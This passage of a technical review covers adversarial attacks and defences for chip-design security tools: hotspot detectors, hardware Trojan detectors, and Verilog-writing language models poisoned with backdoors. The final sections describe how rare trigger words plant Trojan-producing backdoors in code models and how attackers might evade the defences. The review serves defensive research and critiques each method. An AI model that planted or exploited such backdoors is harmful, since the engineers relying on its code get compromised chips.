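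The loss of one AUC point also suggests that flattening does not generally make hotspot detectors more accurate. Pan and colleagues saw a large improvement, while Xie and colleagues saw a slight decline, so a company cannot assume either result for its own detector.

### Looking for a guarantee

All these results are empirical measures of how often particular attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's answer for a given input. No certified bound for hotspot detectors or other layout models appears to have been published.

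*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a general method for deriving an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits on its layers, and uses that limit to calculate a radius around an input within which the classification cannot change. The finite-difference penalty offers no such guarantee, because it only samples the curvature near training examples. Errors in the calculation can undermine the guarantee, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found such errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. It presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof, but only for dense networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, whereas hotspot detectors are convolutional.

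A larger obstacle is that these methods measure a change by its overall size. Switching n pixels from 0 to 1 moves an image a distance of √n, so a certificate would need a radius of about 61 to cover one full-length SRAF. The same radius would cover every other change to about 3,800 pixels, including ones that create or remove a defect by cutting away part of a via. A correct detector has to change its answer for some of those, so for many clips no valid certificate could have that radius.

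The legal changes are easier to count. On the 40 nm grid that Liu and colleagues used, a clip has about 1,600 permitted bars, and at the speed of their black-box search, the detector could test them all in about a minute and a half. If it still flagged the clip each time, that would prove that no single added bar on that grid could make it miss the hotspot. But most successful attacks used more than one bar. Checking all pairs would take up to 1.3 million runs, or about 19 hours per clip, and checking triples would take hundreds of times longer. A useful certificate would have to cover large groups of legal additions and removals at once.

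## Adversarial training for hardware Trojan detectors

A block seller who hides a Trojan in a netlist can rebuild the Trojan from different gates, so that a detector trained on the usual form misses it. Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues (2022) adapted adversarial training to this problem in *R-HTDetector*. On 14 test netlists, their ordinary detector found 75.2% of the Trojan nets before an attack and between 42.2% and 50.2% afterwards. A detector trained on attacked nets found between 78.3% and 85.6%. Adversarial training suits netlists better than layouts in one respect, because a Trojan rebuilt from equivalent gates is still a Trojan, so the defender can label the attacked examples without simulating them.

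### How the detector scores a net

The detector uses 51 numbers that describe the circuit around each net to estimate the probability that the net belongs to a Trojan.

| Number of features | What they record |
|---|---|
| 5 | Gate inputs at each distance from one to five levels from the net |
| 10 | Flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) within one to five levels, on the input side and the output side |
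| 10 | Multiplexers (switches that select one of several signals), counted the same way |
| 10 | Loops, counted the same way |
| 10 | Constants (wires fixed at 0 or 1), counted the same way |
| 6 | Distances to the circuit's nearest input and output, and to the nearest flip-flop and multiplexer on each side |

A neural network with three hidden layers turns these numbers into a probability f(x), and the detector flags the net if the probability is at least 0.5. The gate-input counts are particularly informative because a trigger activated by a rare combination of signals has to take in many signals within a few levels. Scoring each net also shows an engineer where in the circuit the suspected Trojan is.

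These features describe how the circuit is built, not what it computes. Suppose a trigger ends in a four-input AND gate. Replacing that gate with two two-input AND gates that feed a third gives the same result, but the output net now has two gate inputs one level back instead of four, and everything behind the original gate is one level further away. A flip-flop that was five levels back is no longer counted. The replacement changes several of the detector's inputs without changing how the Trojan works.

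Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues point out in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists* that a circuit can be converted into features, but not the reverse. An attacker therefore cannot alter the features directly, as with an image's pixels, and has to replace gates and recompute the features to see the effect. In their experiments, replacing gates lowered the true positive rate by up to 30 percentage points.

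Hasegawa and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit nets to the detector and read the probabilities, but cannot see the weights. This is plausible for a detector that anyone can buy. They cite a commercial tool, HTfinder from Toshiba Information Systems. A dishonest seller could scan a block with such a tool before delivering it.

### Training on the hardest version of each net

To compare possible replacements, the attacker needs a single number for how well the whole Trojan is hidden. Hasegawa and colleagues use the Trojan-net concealment degree:

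TCD_α = −(1/n) · Σ |log f(xₑ)|^α

The sum runs over the Trojan's n nets, and a lower value means better concealment. With α = 1, a Trojan with two nets whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 has a measure of −0.51. Replacing a gate so that the first probability falls to 0.3 lowers the measure to −1.06. With α = 2, the measure rewards further hiding of nets that are already well hidden. With α = ∞, the measure is the highest value of log f(xₑ) among the Trojan's nets, so the attack concentrates on the most conspicuous net. In each case, the attack replaces one gate at a time, up to a fixed number, and keeps the replacement that lowers the measure most.

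A defender cannot train against every value of α. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore train against a variant that considers one net at a time:

TTCD(e) = log f(xₑ)

One replacement changes the features of many nets at once, so the replacements that best hide the whole Trojan are usually not the best for hiding any particular net. The per-net attack searches only for the replacements that best hide net e. If the detector learns to recognise the resulting version, it should recognise the less extreme versions from the circuit-wide attacks more easily.

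The training works as follows:

1. Train the network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on unaltered nets.
2. Draw a batch of 16 nets. Trojan nets are rare, so the training set repeats them until the two classes balance.
3. Run the per-net attack on 10% of the Trojan nets in the batch, using the network's current weights.
4. Add the attacked versions to the batch with the label "Trojan" and update the weights.
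5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches, for 10 epochs.

Because the attack follows the weights as they change, this is closer to the min-max objective than the round-by-round retraining of hotspot detectors.

### Results on Trust-HUB

Hasegawa and colleagues used 14 netlists from Trust-HUB, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. The netlists contain 41,024 normal nets and 410 Trojan nets. They tested each netlist with a detector trained on the other 13 and let the attacks replace five gates. The results are averages over the netlists.

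| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, no attack | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| True positive rate, attack with α = 1 | 42.2% | 78.3% |
| True positive rate, attack with α = 2 | 44.8% | 79.5% |
| True positive rate, attack with α = ∞ | 50.2% | 85.6% |
| True negative rate, no attack | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Oddly, the defended detector scores higher under the third attack than under none, probably because replacing one gate with several adds nets to the Trojan and so changes the denominator of the detection rate. In the netlist RS232-T1000, the ordinary detector found all 36 Trojan nets before the attack and 78.3% after the one with α = ∞, which fits 36 nets out of 46. The detector flagged as many Trojan nets as before, and the rate fell only because the Trojan had ten more nets. The averages therefore overstate the damage to the ordinary detector.

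They also do not show how often an attack hid a Trojan completely. An engineer who investigates every flagged net needs only one correct flag to find the Trojan. On these netlists, no attack hid all of a Trojan's nets, even from the ordinary detector, although several left only one net flagged.

Half the netlists are versions of one small circuit, RS232, each with 273 to 292 normal nets. When one version is the test case, the other six are in the training data, which makes the test fairly easy. Under the attack with α = 1, the defended detector found an average of 97.7% of the Trojan nets in the RS232 versions and 58.8% in the other seven netlists. The 58.8% is probably a better guide to how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar block, and it is still much higher than the ordinary detector's 30.8% on the same seven netlists.

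Hasegawa and colleagues also trained the two detectors with different settings, running the ordinary one for 50 epochs in batches of two nets and the defended one for 10 epochs in batches of 16. Some of the improvement without an attack, from 75.2% to 83.5%, may come from those settings. Training an ordinary detector with the defended one's settings would have separated their effect from that of the attacked examples.

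### The cost in false alarms

As with layout clips, even a small fall in the true negative rate matters, because almost all the nets in a circuit are normal. In s38417-T200, which has 5,798 normal nets and 15 Trojan nets, the rate fell from 100% to 98.7%. This means about

5,798 × 0.013 ≈ 75

false alarms. Without an attack, the defended detector finds 11 of the 15 Trojan nets, so about one flag in eight is correct. The ordinary detector finds only six, but with almost no false alarms. For an engineer who has to investigate every flag, the ordinary detector's short list might be more useful, at least until someone attacks it.

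False alarms are much more common in s35932-T100, and the defence has little to do with this. The detector wrongly flags about 1,840 of the 6,407 normal nets with ordinary training and about 1,970 with adversarial training. In the other 13 netlists together, adversarial training raises the number of false alarms from about 170 to about 380. On a chip with a million nets, the average rates would produce 32,000 false alarms with ordinary training and 54,000 with adversarial training.

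Hasegawa and colleagues attribute the increase to their choice of training examples. They attacked only Trojan nets, so training enlarged the region of feature space that the detector treats as Trojan. They suggest countering this by adding attacked normal nets to the training set. This would also keep the detector from treating the replacement patterns themselves as a sign of a Trojan. The same risk arises with added SRAFs in retrained hotspot detectors.

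### A Trojan that neither detector recognises

The defence helped least on s35932-T200. The defended detector found 9.1% of the Trojan nets under the attack with α = 1 and 13.6% under the attack with α = 2, which is consistent with two and three nets out of 22. The ordinary detector found one.

Both detectors found only one of the 12 original, unaltered nets, so the attack is not the main cause of the misses. This Trojan evidently looks unlike those in the other 13 netlists. Adversarial training teaches a detector to recognise altered versions of known Trojans, so it is unlikely to help much with a kind of Trojan missing from the training data. A wider range of Trojans in the training set would probably help more.

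The percentages make this result look worse than it is, because the defended detector raises only about six false alarms in this netlist. An engineer who checked every flag would look at eight or nine nets, two or three of which would be part of the Trojan.

### Which detector the attacks targeted

Hasegawa and colleagues describe their experiment in two conflicting ways. They first say the attacker generates all the examples against the ordinary detector, but when reporting the results, they say they attack each detector separately and test it on the examples generated against it. The first version is a much easier test for the defended detector, because the attack isn't aimed at it.

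The percentages favour the first account. The number of nets that an attack adds depends on the replacements it chooses. In s35932-T100, the results for the three attacks imply totals of 26, 24 and 25 Trojan nets, and each total fits both detectors:

| Attack | Ordinary detector | Defended detector |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 34.6% = 9 of 26 | 46.2% = 12 of 26 |
| α = 2 | 37.5% = 9 of 24 | 54.2% = 13 of 24 |
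| α = ∞ | 68.0% = 17 of 25 | 80.0% = 20 of 25 |

The totals also match in the other netlists wherever the percentages allow a check. An attack that searched for each detector's weaknesses separately would surely have chosen different replacements in some netlists and produced different totals. So both detectors most likely scored the same altered circuits.

If so, the 78.3% measures how well the defended detector recognises Trojans that an attacker rebuilt to fool a different model. This still matters to a seller who cannot query the buyer's detector. But a second undefended Trojan detector, trained from a different random start, might also have done fairly well on these circuits, as a second undefended hotspot detector did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Without such a detector for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training. An attacker who can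 query the defended detector would also probably do better than the table suggests.

### Results on TRIT-TC

Hasegawa and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 netlists from TRIT-TC, a benchmark whose Trojans come from an automatic insertion tool. Each Trojan has only four to nine nets. The ordinary detector found 79.2% of the Trojan nets without an attack and between 32.3% and 32.8% under the three attacks. The defended detector found 94.9% without an attack and 74.4%, 74.4% and 79.8% under attack.

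Five of the 45 attacks hid every net of a Trojan from the ordinary detector, but none did so against the defended one. This result supports the defence more strongly than the Trust-HUB averages do, because the seller needs to hide the whole Trojan. As with those averages, though, it is unclear which detector the attacks targeted.

The increase in false alarms was also larger. The average true negative rate fell from 95.9% to 85.3%. In c3540-T001, it fell from 99.7% to 64.6%, which raised the number of false alarms from about four to about 420 in a circuit with six Trojan nets. Across all 15 unattacked netlists, the defended detector found 81 of the 86 Trojan nets instead of 66, but raised about 3,400 false alarms instead of about 950. Hasegawa and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to the size of the Trojans, whose features tend to resemble those of normal nets. They consider the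 detector's performance sufficient, but it would not be for most buyers, since the detector flags about 40 normal nets for every Trojan net it finds.

### The robustness theorem

Hasegawa and colleagues also present a proof that adversarial training with the per-net attack makes a detector recognise every example the circuit-wide attacks can generate. It treats the 51 features of a net as a point in space. Let x be the original Trojan net and x* the version that the per-net attack produces. These two points are opposite corners of a box, which contains every point

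x′ = x + γ · (x* − x)

where γ holds a separate number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The proof says that a circuit-wide attack moves each feature in the same direction as the per-net attack but no further, so the result lies inside the box. The detector has learned to classify both corners as Trojan, and the proof concludes that it will classify everything between them as Trojan too.

This depends on the per-net attack finding the example with the lowest probability within a small distance of x. The program chooses the best replacement one step at a time, which may not lead to the best combination. Hasegawa and colleagues assume that replacing the gates closest to the net changes its features most and therefore hides it best. But a neural network's output may not fall steadily as its inputs move further from their original values, so a smaller change may hide the net better.

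The box must also contain no training examples of normal nets. Hasegawa and colleagues argue that it probably won't, because the attack moves the features only a short distance. But counts and distances change in whole steps, and a box only a few steps wide can easily include normal nets when the Trojan resembles them, as it often does in TRIT-TC.

Even if the box were empty, the proof would be incomplete, because it assumes that a continuous, well-trained detector would then assign the whole box to the Trojan class, which is most of what needs to be proved. A continuous function can equal 0.9 at two corners and 0.3 halfway between them. If an attack changes ten features, the box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and training determines the detector's output at only two of them.

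The theorem also covers only nets the detector has trained on, while a buyer wants to find Trojans in a new block. On the Trust-HUB netlists, which were new to the detectors that scored them, the defended detector missed about 22% of Trojan nets under the attack with α = 1. The theorem gives a reason to prefer the per-net attack for training, but it does not guarantee that a detector will catch a particular Trojan.

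### Replacements outside the training set

Training and testing used the same 16 replacement patterns. Twelve replace a logic gate with several gates, and the other four replace a multiplexer, a wire or a flip-flop. Hasegawa and colleagues mention other replacements that they left out, such as those based on De Morgan's laws, which turn an AND into an OR with inverted inputs and output. The theorem also requires each pattern to move a feature in only one direction. The patterns did not cover some gates in TRIT-TC, such as five-input ORs, so the attack had fewer options than a real attacker would have.

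A seller also does not have to keep a modified Trojan exactly equivalent to the original. The block must do what the buyer expects, but nobody checks whether the Trojan behaves precisely as it did before. Hasegawa and colleagues allowed one of the flip-flop patterns because a Trojan does not have to meet strict operating conditions. A seller could go further and redesign the trigger, and a detector trained on 16 equivalent replacements may not recognise the result.

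A defender can instead choose features that gate replacement does not affect. Some detectors estimate how hard each signal is to control and observe. Hasegawa and colleagues note that equivalent replacements leave these estimates largely unchanged, although a redesigned trigger could change them. They suggest combining both kinds of feature. A defender could also resynthesise a purchased netlist before scanning it, because synthesis tools remove redundant structures such as two inverters in a row. This would undo some replacements with little effort, but Hasegawa and colleagues did not test it.

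Learning directly from the circuit graph may also help. *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection* (2024) reports that replacing hand-made features with graph learning reduced the average drop in recall (the true positive rate) on altered circuits from 52.35% to 7.29%. The adversarially trained detector had a comparable drop of about five points on Trust-HUB, but the experiments differ too much to rank the two methods. Automated searches such as NetDeTox can still evade graph networks.

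### Detectors that measure finished chips

Some Trojan detectors use side-channel measurements, such as a manufactured chip's power consumption or the speed of small test circuits on it. They can also catch a Trojan that the foundry added. To evade these detectors, an attacker must change a physical signal, so the defender has to train on altered measurements rather than altered netlists.

Adversarial training has had mixed results. Researchers at Wright State University tested several supervised and unsupervised detectors in 2024 and reported an average attack success rate of 81%. That figure is doubtful because the averages for the separate groups of models were 32%, 47% and 61%, which cannot average 81%. Adversarial training made models trained on many features 21% more robust on average, but with few features it made all the unsupervised models and most of the supervised ones easier to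 attack. *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace* (Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani, 2024) found that adversarial training helped a power-based detector less against strong perturbations than weak ones, and reduced its accuracy when there was no attack.

A later Wright State paper, *Adversarial Attack Resilient ML-Assisted Golden Free Approach for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), gives a much better result. Its detector uses the frequencies of 32 ring oscillators, loops of inverters that slow down slightly when nearby circuitry draws power. The original model clustered these measurements without using labels and was 72.4% accurate, falling to 55.2% under attack. The defended system reached 99.05% accuracy.

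Little of that gain can be confidently credited to adversarial training. The defended system is a different kind of model, a supervised classifier trained on the measurements that the clustering had grouped most reliably, and the paper attributes the improvement over the original accuracy to this filtering. The same attack produced the training and test examples, and it altered the extracted features rather than a circuit. The dataset covers only 18 chips. Its "Trojan-free" measurements come from chips with inactive Trojans, so the system learned to detect a running Trojan, but a real one may stay dormant throughout testing.

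With so few chips to measure, a defender might add synthetic training data, as Ghimire, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarially Robust Hardware Trojan Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation*. Synthetic measurements could fill gaps between real ones and make the detector less sensitive to small changes. But a generator trained on 18 chips has no information about how a nineteenth would vary, so the test set should contain only real chips that neither the generator nor the detector has used.

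## Defending code-generating models against poisoned training data

Trojan detectors examine a circuit after it is written, but an engineer who gets the circuit from a poisoned language model may have no reason to suspect a Trojan. Two groups published defences for such models in 2026. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model chooses each word of its code, which cut the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%. RTLGuard instead retrains the model with help from a trusted one, which cut the rate from 91% to 16% when the two models were the same size. Neither group tested its defence against an attacker who had prepared for it.

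### How a model learns a backdoor from public code

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Fine-tuning on pairs of a request x and its code y adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. If the training examples that contain a certain rare word all continue with bad code, the model lowers its loss by writing bad code after that word and good code otherwise. A hotspot detector learns an insider's trigger shape in much the same way.

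In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a backdoor attack on Llama-3-8B, a general language model that they fine-tuned on public Verilog. Their attacker controls some of the training data, for example by owning a public repository, but not the training process. They counted words in a Verilog corpus to find rare ones to use as triggers, since a common word would set off the backdoor too often. They then wrote bad versions of ordinary designs and used GPT-3.5 to produce many variants of both the good and bad designs. For each kind of design, they mixed four or five poisoned examples with about 95 clean ones.

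In other case studies, Mankali and colleagues used different triggers: words in a code comment, a module name, a signal name, and logic that responds to the falling edge of the clock. One backdoor produced a slow adder. The rest added logic that misbehaves for a single input value, such as a memory that returns wrong data at one address. The researchers report that a backdoored memory model produced the malicious logic reliably, but they give no attack success rates.

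### Why the usual tests miss it

A company that tests a model on a benchmark before using it might miss a backdoor. On VerilogEval, the backdoored models had a pass@1 (the share of problems solved by the first answer) between 0.95 and 0.97 times that of the clean model, because the benchmark's requests rarely contain the unusual words that trigger the backdoor.

Testing the generated code is more useful, but whether it catches a backdoor depends on what the backdoor adds. The malicious code compiles because the attacker wrote valid Verilog. The slow adder passes every functional test, just as the insider's poisoned layout clips passed simulation. A timing report would show the adder's delay, but only an engineer who knew how fast it should be would recognize the problem.

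A test could catch a hidden Trojan by supplying the input that makes it produce wrong outputs. If the Trojan waits for one value of an 8-bit signal, 1,000 random tests have a 98% chance of including that value, but for a 32-bit signal, even a million tests have only a 0.02% chance. Mankali and colleagues accept that ordinary verification might catch simple Trojans like theirs, and expect real attackers to choose rarer trigger conditions.

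### Filtering the training code

The obvious defense is to remove poisoned examples before training. Mankali and colleagues tried deleting all comments, which removes any triggers hidden in them. But this lowered the model's pass@1 by a factor of 1.62, or about 38%, because comments also help a model connect English with Verilog. Deleting comments also would not remove triggers in requests or signal names.

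*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filters both the request and the code in each training pair. It writes several paraphrases of the request and keeps the one that a small model rates least suspicious. That model learned from scores based on Trojan-related terms and odd numeric conditions. For the code, SafeTune builds a graph of how data flow between signals, uses a graph neural network to estimate the probability of a Trojan, and discards the pair if that probability is above a threshold. It can also paraphrase users' requests once the code-generating model is in service, to try to remove a trigger.

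The experiment started with 70 known Trojans in five kinds of design, and ChatGPT-5.1 expanded them into 2,500 samples. The table shows how often the model wrote a Trojan in response to 125 test requests containing triggers.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrased requests | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

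Filtering alone had almost no effect, even though the filter was trained on variants of the same 70 Trojans it had to find. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many poisoned pairs it removed. A filter may have to remove nearly all of them, since Yang and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded 46% of the time on average when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

The models' VerilogEval scores hardly changed. For the Qwen model, all three reported scores are identical with and without filtering, which would be surprising if the filter had changed much of the training data. Paraphrasing helped far more, but not for every design. For Trojans in a PIC microcontroller, the Qwen model's rate stayed at 80% with paraphrasing alone.

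### Making a trained model forget

If a company finds poisoned data after training, it can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a model so that it no longer reproduces chosen examples. *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on a Llama 3.1-8B model fine-tuned on ordinary Verilog plus 835 poisoned designs. Before unlearning, the overlap between the model's output and the original poisoned code was 94.3%. Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the unwanted examples, cut it to 2.8%. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of those examples, cut it to 8.5%.

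However, gradient ascent can leave a model unable to write correct code. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues made models forget a set of benchmark problems and then tested them on VerilogEval. After three rounds of gradient ascent, pass@1 was zero, compared with 35% after RMU and 38% for a model that had never seen those problems. RMU therefore looks like the better choice, although it may affect code quality differently when used to make a model forget Trojans.

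Knechtel and colleagues say another method, SimNPO, can remove backdoors while preserving coding ability, but the measurements only partly support this. SimNPO left the overlap with the poisoned code at 67.5%, although a second measure of memorisation fell to zero, and Wang and colleagues themselves consider it less suitable for malicious code. Text overlap is also an indirect measure, because a model could write the same Trojan using different code.

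All six methods require access to the poisoned examples. A company that buys a model from a third party does not have them, so it needs a defence that works on the model alone.

### Comparing two readings of a request

Semantic Consensus Decoding assumes that a trigger is usually in a part of the request that does not affect what the circuit must do. In "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter", the word "security" changes no test result, whereas "8-bit" and "synchronous" do. The defence works as follows:

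1. A small language model, the extractor, reduces the full request to its functional requirements, here "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. For each new token, the code model computes its logits twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted version.
3. The program measures how far apart the two sets of logits are.
4. It combines them, giving the full request less influence the more they differ.

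With ℓ_full and ℓ_key for the two sets of logits and V for the size of the vocabulary, the distance is

D = √( (1/V) · Σ (ℓ_full,i − ℓ_key,i)² )

and the model chooses the next token from

ℓ = ℓ_key + e^(−βD) · (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)

Yang and colleagues set β to 1.5. If the readings nearly agree, with D = 0.1, the program keeps 86% of the difference between them, so harmless style preferences still have an effect. If a trigger pushes the readings apart to D = 2, the program keeps only 5%.

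The extractor has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on requests that two Verilog engineers and GPT-4o had reduced to their functional content. It adds at most 0.2 seconds per request. Computing the logits twice would roughly double the generation time, though code optimisations recover some of that time. The defender needs no training data or knowledge of the trigger, but needs the complete logits at every step. A company can easily get these from a model on its own machines, but often can't from a cloud service that returns only text.

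### Results against three triggers

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) on 12,000 Verilog examples, 5% of them poisoned. The triggers were the meaningless token "cf" repeated three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security". Each trigger made the model add a hidden register that copies the circuit's input. The register does not affect the outputs, so the circuit still passes functional tests.

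The table shows average results on VerilogEval with a trigger in every request. Attack success is the share of all requests for which the model wrote the hidden register. Pass@1 covers only DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen, which averaged 42.0% without poison or a trigger.

| Defence | "cf" | Sentence | "security" | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 88% | 43.9% |
| ONION (delete the five oddest tokens) | 36% | 65% | 79% | 38.0% |
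| Translation into Chinese and back | 51% | 68% | 86% | 45.1% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5 | 12% | 10% | 49% | 41.8% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 5% | 1% | 1% | 43.6% |

The trigger "security" is the hardest for the other defences to handle. It looks natural, so ONION seldom deletes it, and a paraphrase may replace it with "secure", which can still activate the backdoor. The extractor removes such words.

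The paper reports an average attack success rate of 1.4% on ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic problems. Its results for different values of β imply 2.6% at the same setting, apparently because the lower average includes CodeLlama results from a higher β. The defence works well by either figure. It also remained effective when Yang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 10%, with average attack success never above 5%, and when they used Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

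The defence's effect on code quality is less clear. Yang and colleagues report that it raised CodeLlama's pass@1 by 8.9 points over an unpoisoned model. But the defended model's percentages match a test set of 132 problems for one trigger and 84 for the other two, rather than the benchmark's full 156. If the missing problems were harder than average, some or all of the gain comes from leaving them out. Results for the other two models cover all 156 problems and show almost no change.

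These scores also come from requests with triggers, but nearly all of a company's requests would have none. A test on ordinary requests would show whether the extractor removes useful information. Two engineers examined 100 extractions and rated 80 as complete, 17 as slightly faulty and 3 as failures that would affect the code.

The test may also have favored the extractor. The paper's examples of correct extraction remove "cf", "security" and "Make sure the code is correct", the same triggers used in the test. If the extractor was trained on such examples, it had already learned to delete those triggers. Repeating the test with trigger phrases absent from its training data would show whether it can also remove unfamiliar ones.

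### Triggers in the functional part of a request

If the trigger is a functional requirement, the extractor keeps it. Both readings then contain the trigger, both sets of logits favour the bad code, and D is close to zero. Because the two sets agree, the program lets the backdoor work almost as if there were no defence.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such attacks are impractical, for three reasons. Changing a functional requirement may make the circuit fail its tests. A functional phrase rare enough not to trigger the attack by accident may be too rare for the model to learn from. And an attacker cannot know which requirements a victim will ask for.

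The first reason seems weak because an attacker does not have to change anyone's request. The attacker can choose as a trigger a requirement that some engineers already write, then wait for one of them to use it. Mankali and colleagues did this in *RTL-Breaker* (2024) with the falling clock edge, which determines when a circuit responds, so a good extractor must keep it. Their signal-name trigger poses a similar problem, since signals need the names that the rest of the design expects. Yang and colleagues cite *RTL-Breaker* in support of their assumption but tested only its adjective trigger.

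The paper does not test any functional trigger. It does test an extreme version of the defence in which the second reading contains only the module header, which lists the circuit's inputs and outputs. This version stopped all attacks with the original three triggers at β = 1.5, but pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1% because different circuits, such as an adder and a multiplier, can have the same inputs and outputs. It would not remove a trigger in a signal name, because the header includes that name.

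A second kind of attacker could exploit the formula for D. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on a trigger's effect. If the trigger shifts the logits by Δ and D is about equal to Δ, the remaining shift is Δ · e^(−βΔ). This is at most 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at β = 1.5, which is too small to change many choices.

However, D averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raises the logit of one token by Δ and leaves the others unchanged, D is only Δ/√V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a rise of 10 gives D = 0.056, and 92% of the rise remains. The limit therefore applies only to backdoors that shift most logits by similar amounts. The backdoors in the experiment evidently shifted enough logits for the defence to work. A supplier who controls the whole training process might be able to plant a backdoor that shifts fewer logits, but Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls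 only the data and did not test this case.

### Retraining with a clean teacher

RTLGuard changes the model instead of the way it writes. Rezakhani and colleagues call the suspect model the student. The teacher is a smaller or equally large model that the defender fine-tunes on trusted pairs of requests and RTL code, 5,000 of them in the experiment. The defender then freezes the teacher and trains the student on trusted pairs to minimise

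L = L_CE + 0.9 · L_KD + 0.03 · L_FA

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the trusted code. L_KD measures how far the student's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's. L_FA is the squared distance between the two models' internal representations, after a matrix W converts the teacher's into the student's format. All three are computed on the code but not the request.

The defender freezes the student's original weights and trains only W and an adapter, which corrects selected weight matrices by adding the product of two thin matrices to each. At the rank of 16 used here, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 new parameters instead of 16.8 million. After one pass through the data, the defender discards the teacher and W, so the repaired model runs without a second model.

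Rezakhani and colleagues trained the poisoned students on 8,000 examples with Trojans and 2,000 without. They then gave each student 100 held-out requests and used another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to judge whether the resulting code contained a Trojan. The table shows the best reported teacher for each student in the main test. Pass@1 is from VerilogEval.

| Student | Teacher | Attack success, before and after | Pass@1 before poisoning | Pass@1 poisoned | Pass@1 repaired |
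|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen 7B | 91%, 16% | 32.1% | 19.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen 3B | 94%, 18% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| CodeV-R1 | Qwen 3B | 68%, 16% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Qwen 3B | 93%, 18% | 35.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% |

Smaller teachers worked less well. With a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters, the first student's attack success rate fell only to 32%. Most of the remaining Trojans changed what the circuit does. Trojans that leak information, block the circuit's operation or slow it down were easier to remove.

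For the first student, Rezakhani and colleagues also adapted two general backdoor defences. With Neural Attention Distillation, which also uses a teacher, attack success was 24% and pass@1 was 44.2%. With Selective Amnesia, the figures were 22% and 29.5%. RTLGuard allowed only six to eight fewer successful attacks per 100 requests, a difference that could be chance, but its code quality was much higher than Selective Amnesia's.

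Fine-tuning the first student's adapter on the trusted pairs, without the teacher, achieved much of the repair, cutting attack success from 91% to 30%. Adding the two teacher terms cut it further to 16% and raised pass@1 from 31.4% to 45.5%.

### What RTLGuard repaired

The poisoning of these student models was not very stealthy. Four fifths of their last training examples contained Trojans, compared with about one in twenty in *RTL-Breaker*, and poisoning cut their pass@1 by 13 to 28 points. A company that tested such a model on VerilogEval would probably reject it for its poor results, without needing a separate defence.

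The models may not have had a backdoor in the usual sense either. Rezakhani and colleagues describe rare conditions that activate the Trojans inside the generated circuits, but they don't describe a trigger word in the requests. They also report that, before repair, the attack success rates were just as high on a second test set of 100 requests randomly selected from another dataset. This suggests that the student models had learned to add Trojans to almost every circuit they generated.

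A flaw that appears on ordinary requests is easier to correct than a backdoor with a rare trigger, because training on ordinary requests directly opposes it. A model that writes bad code only when a request contains one rare word already writes good code for most of the trusted requests, so the training has little to correct. Running RTLGuard on models poisoned with the data that Mankali and colleagues published would be a much better test.

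The defence assumes that the trusted pairs and the teacher's starting model are both clean. A supplier who expected the repair could try to plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, or spread it across all the student's weights. Rezakhani and colleagues tested neither attack. In their experiment, the poisoning and the repair used adapters of the same rank, so the repair had as much capacity as the poisoning.

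In the most successful case, the teacher is a trusted model of the same size as the student, so a company could simply use the teacher instead of repairing the student. The defence makes more sense when the student is much better than any clean model available. CodeV-R1 was the only such student, and the repair cut its pass@1 from 57.1% to 31.4%, slightly below that of an untouched Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

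### Scanning the generated code

Since both defences leave some Trojans, a company can also scan the code before using it. *TrojanLoC* (2025) presents a scanner that works directly on RTL. According to Knechtel and colleagues, a language model fine-tuned on RTL converts each module and each line into a list of numbers, and a simpler classifier uses these to decide which contain malicious logic. This method keeps information that graph-based detectors discard, such as signal names. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that the scanner has an F1 score of 99% for whole modules. F1 combines the share of Trojans found with the share of warnings that are correct.

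Most warnings could still be false, as with the netlist detectors. If one module in 1,000 contains a Trojan and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean modules, it raises about ten false alarms for each Trojan. Attackers can also rewrite code until a scanner no longer flags it, as TrojanGYM did against graph-based detectors, and no published test appears to have tried this on TrojanLoC. A scanner for malicious logic would not flag the slow adder, because the adder contains no malicious logic.

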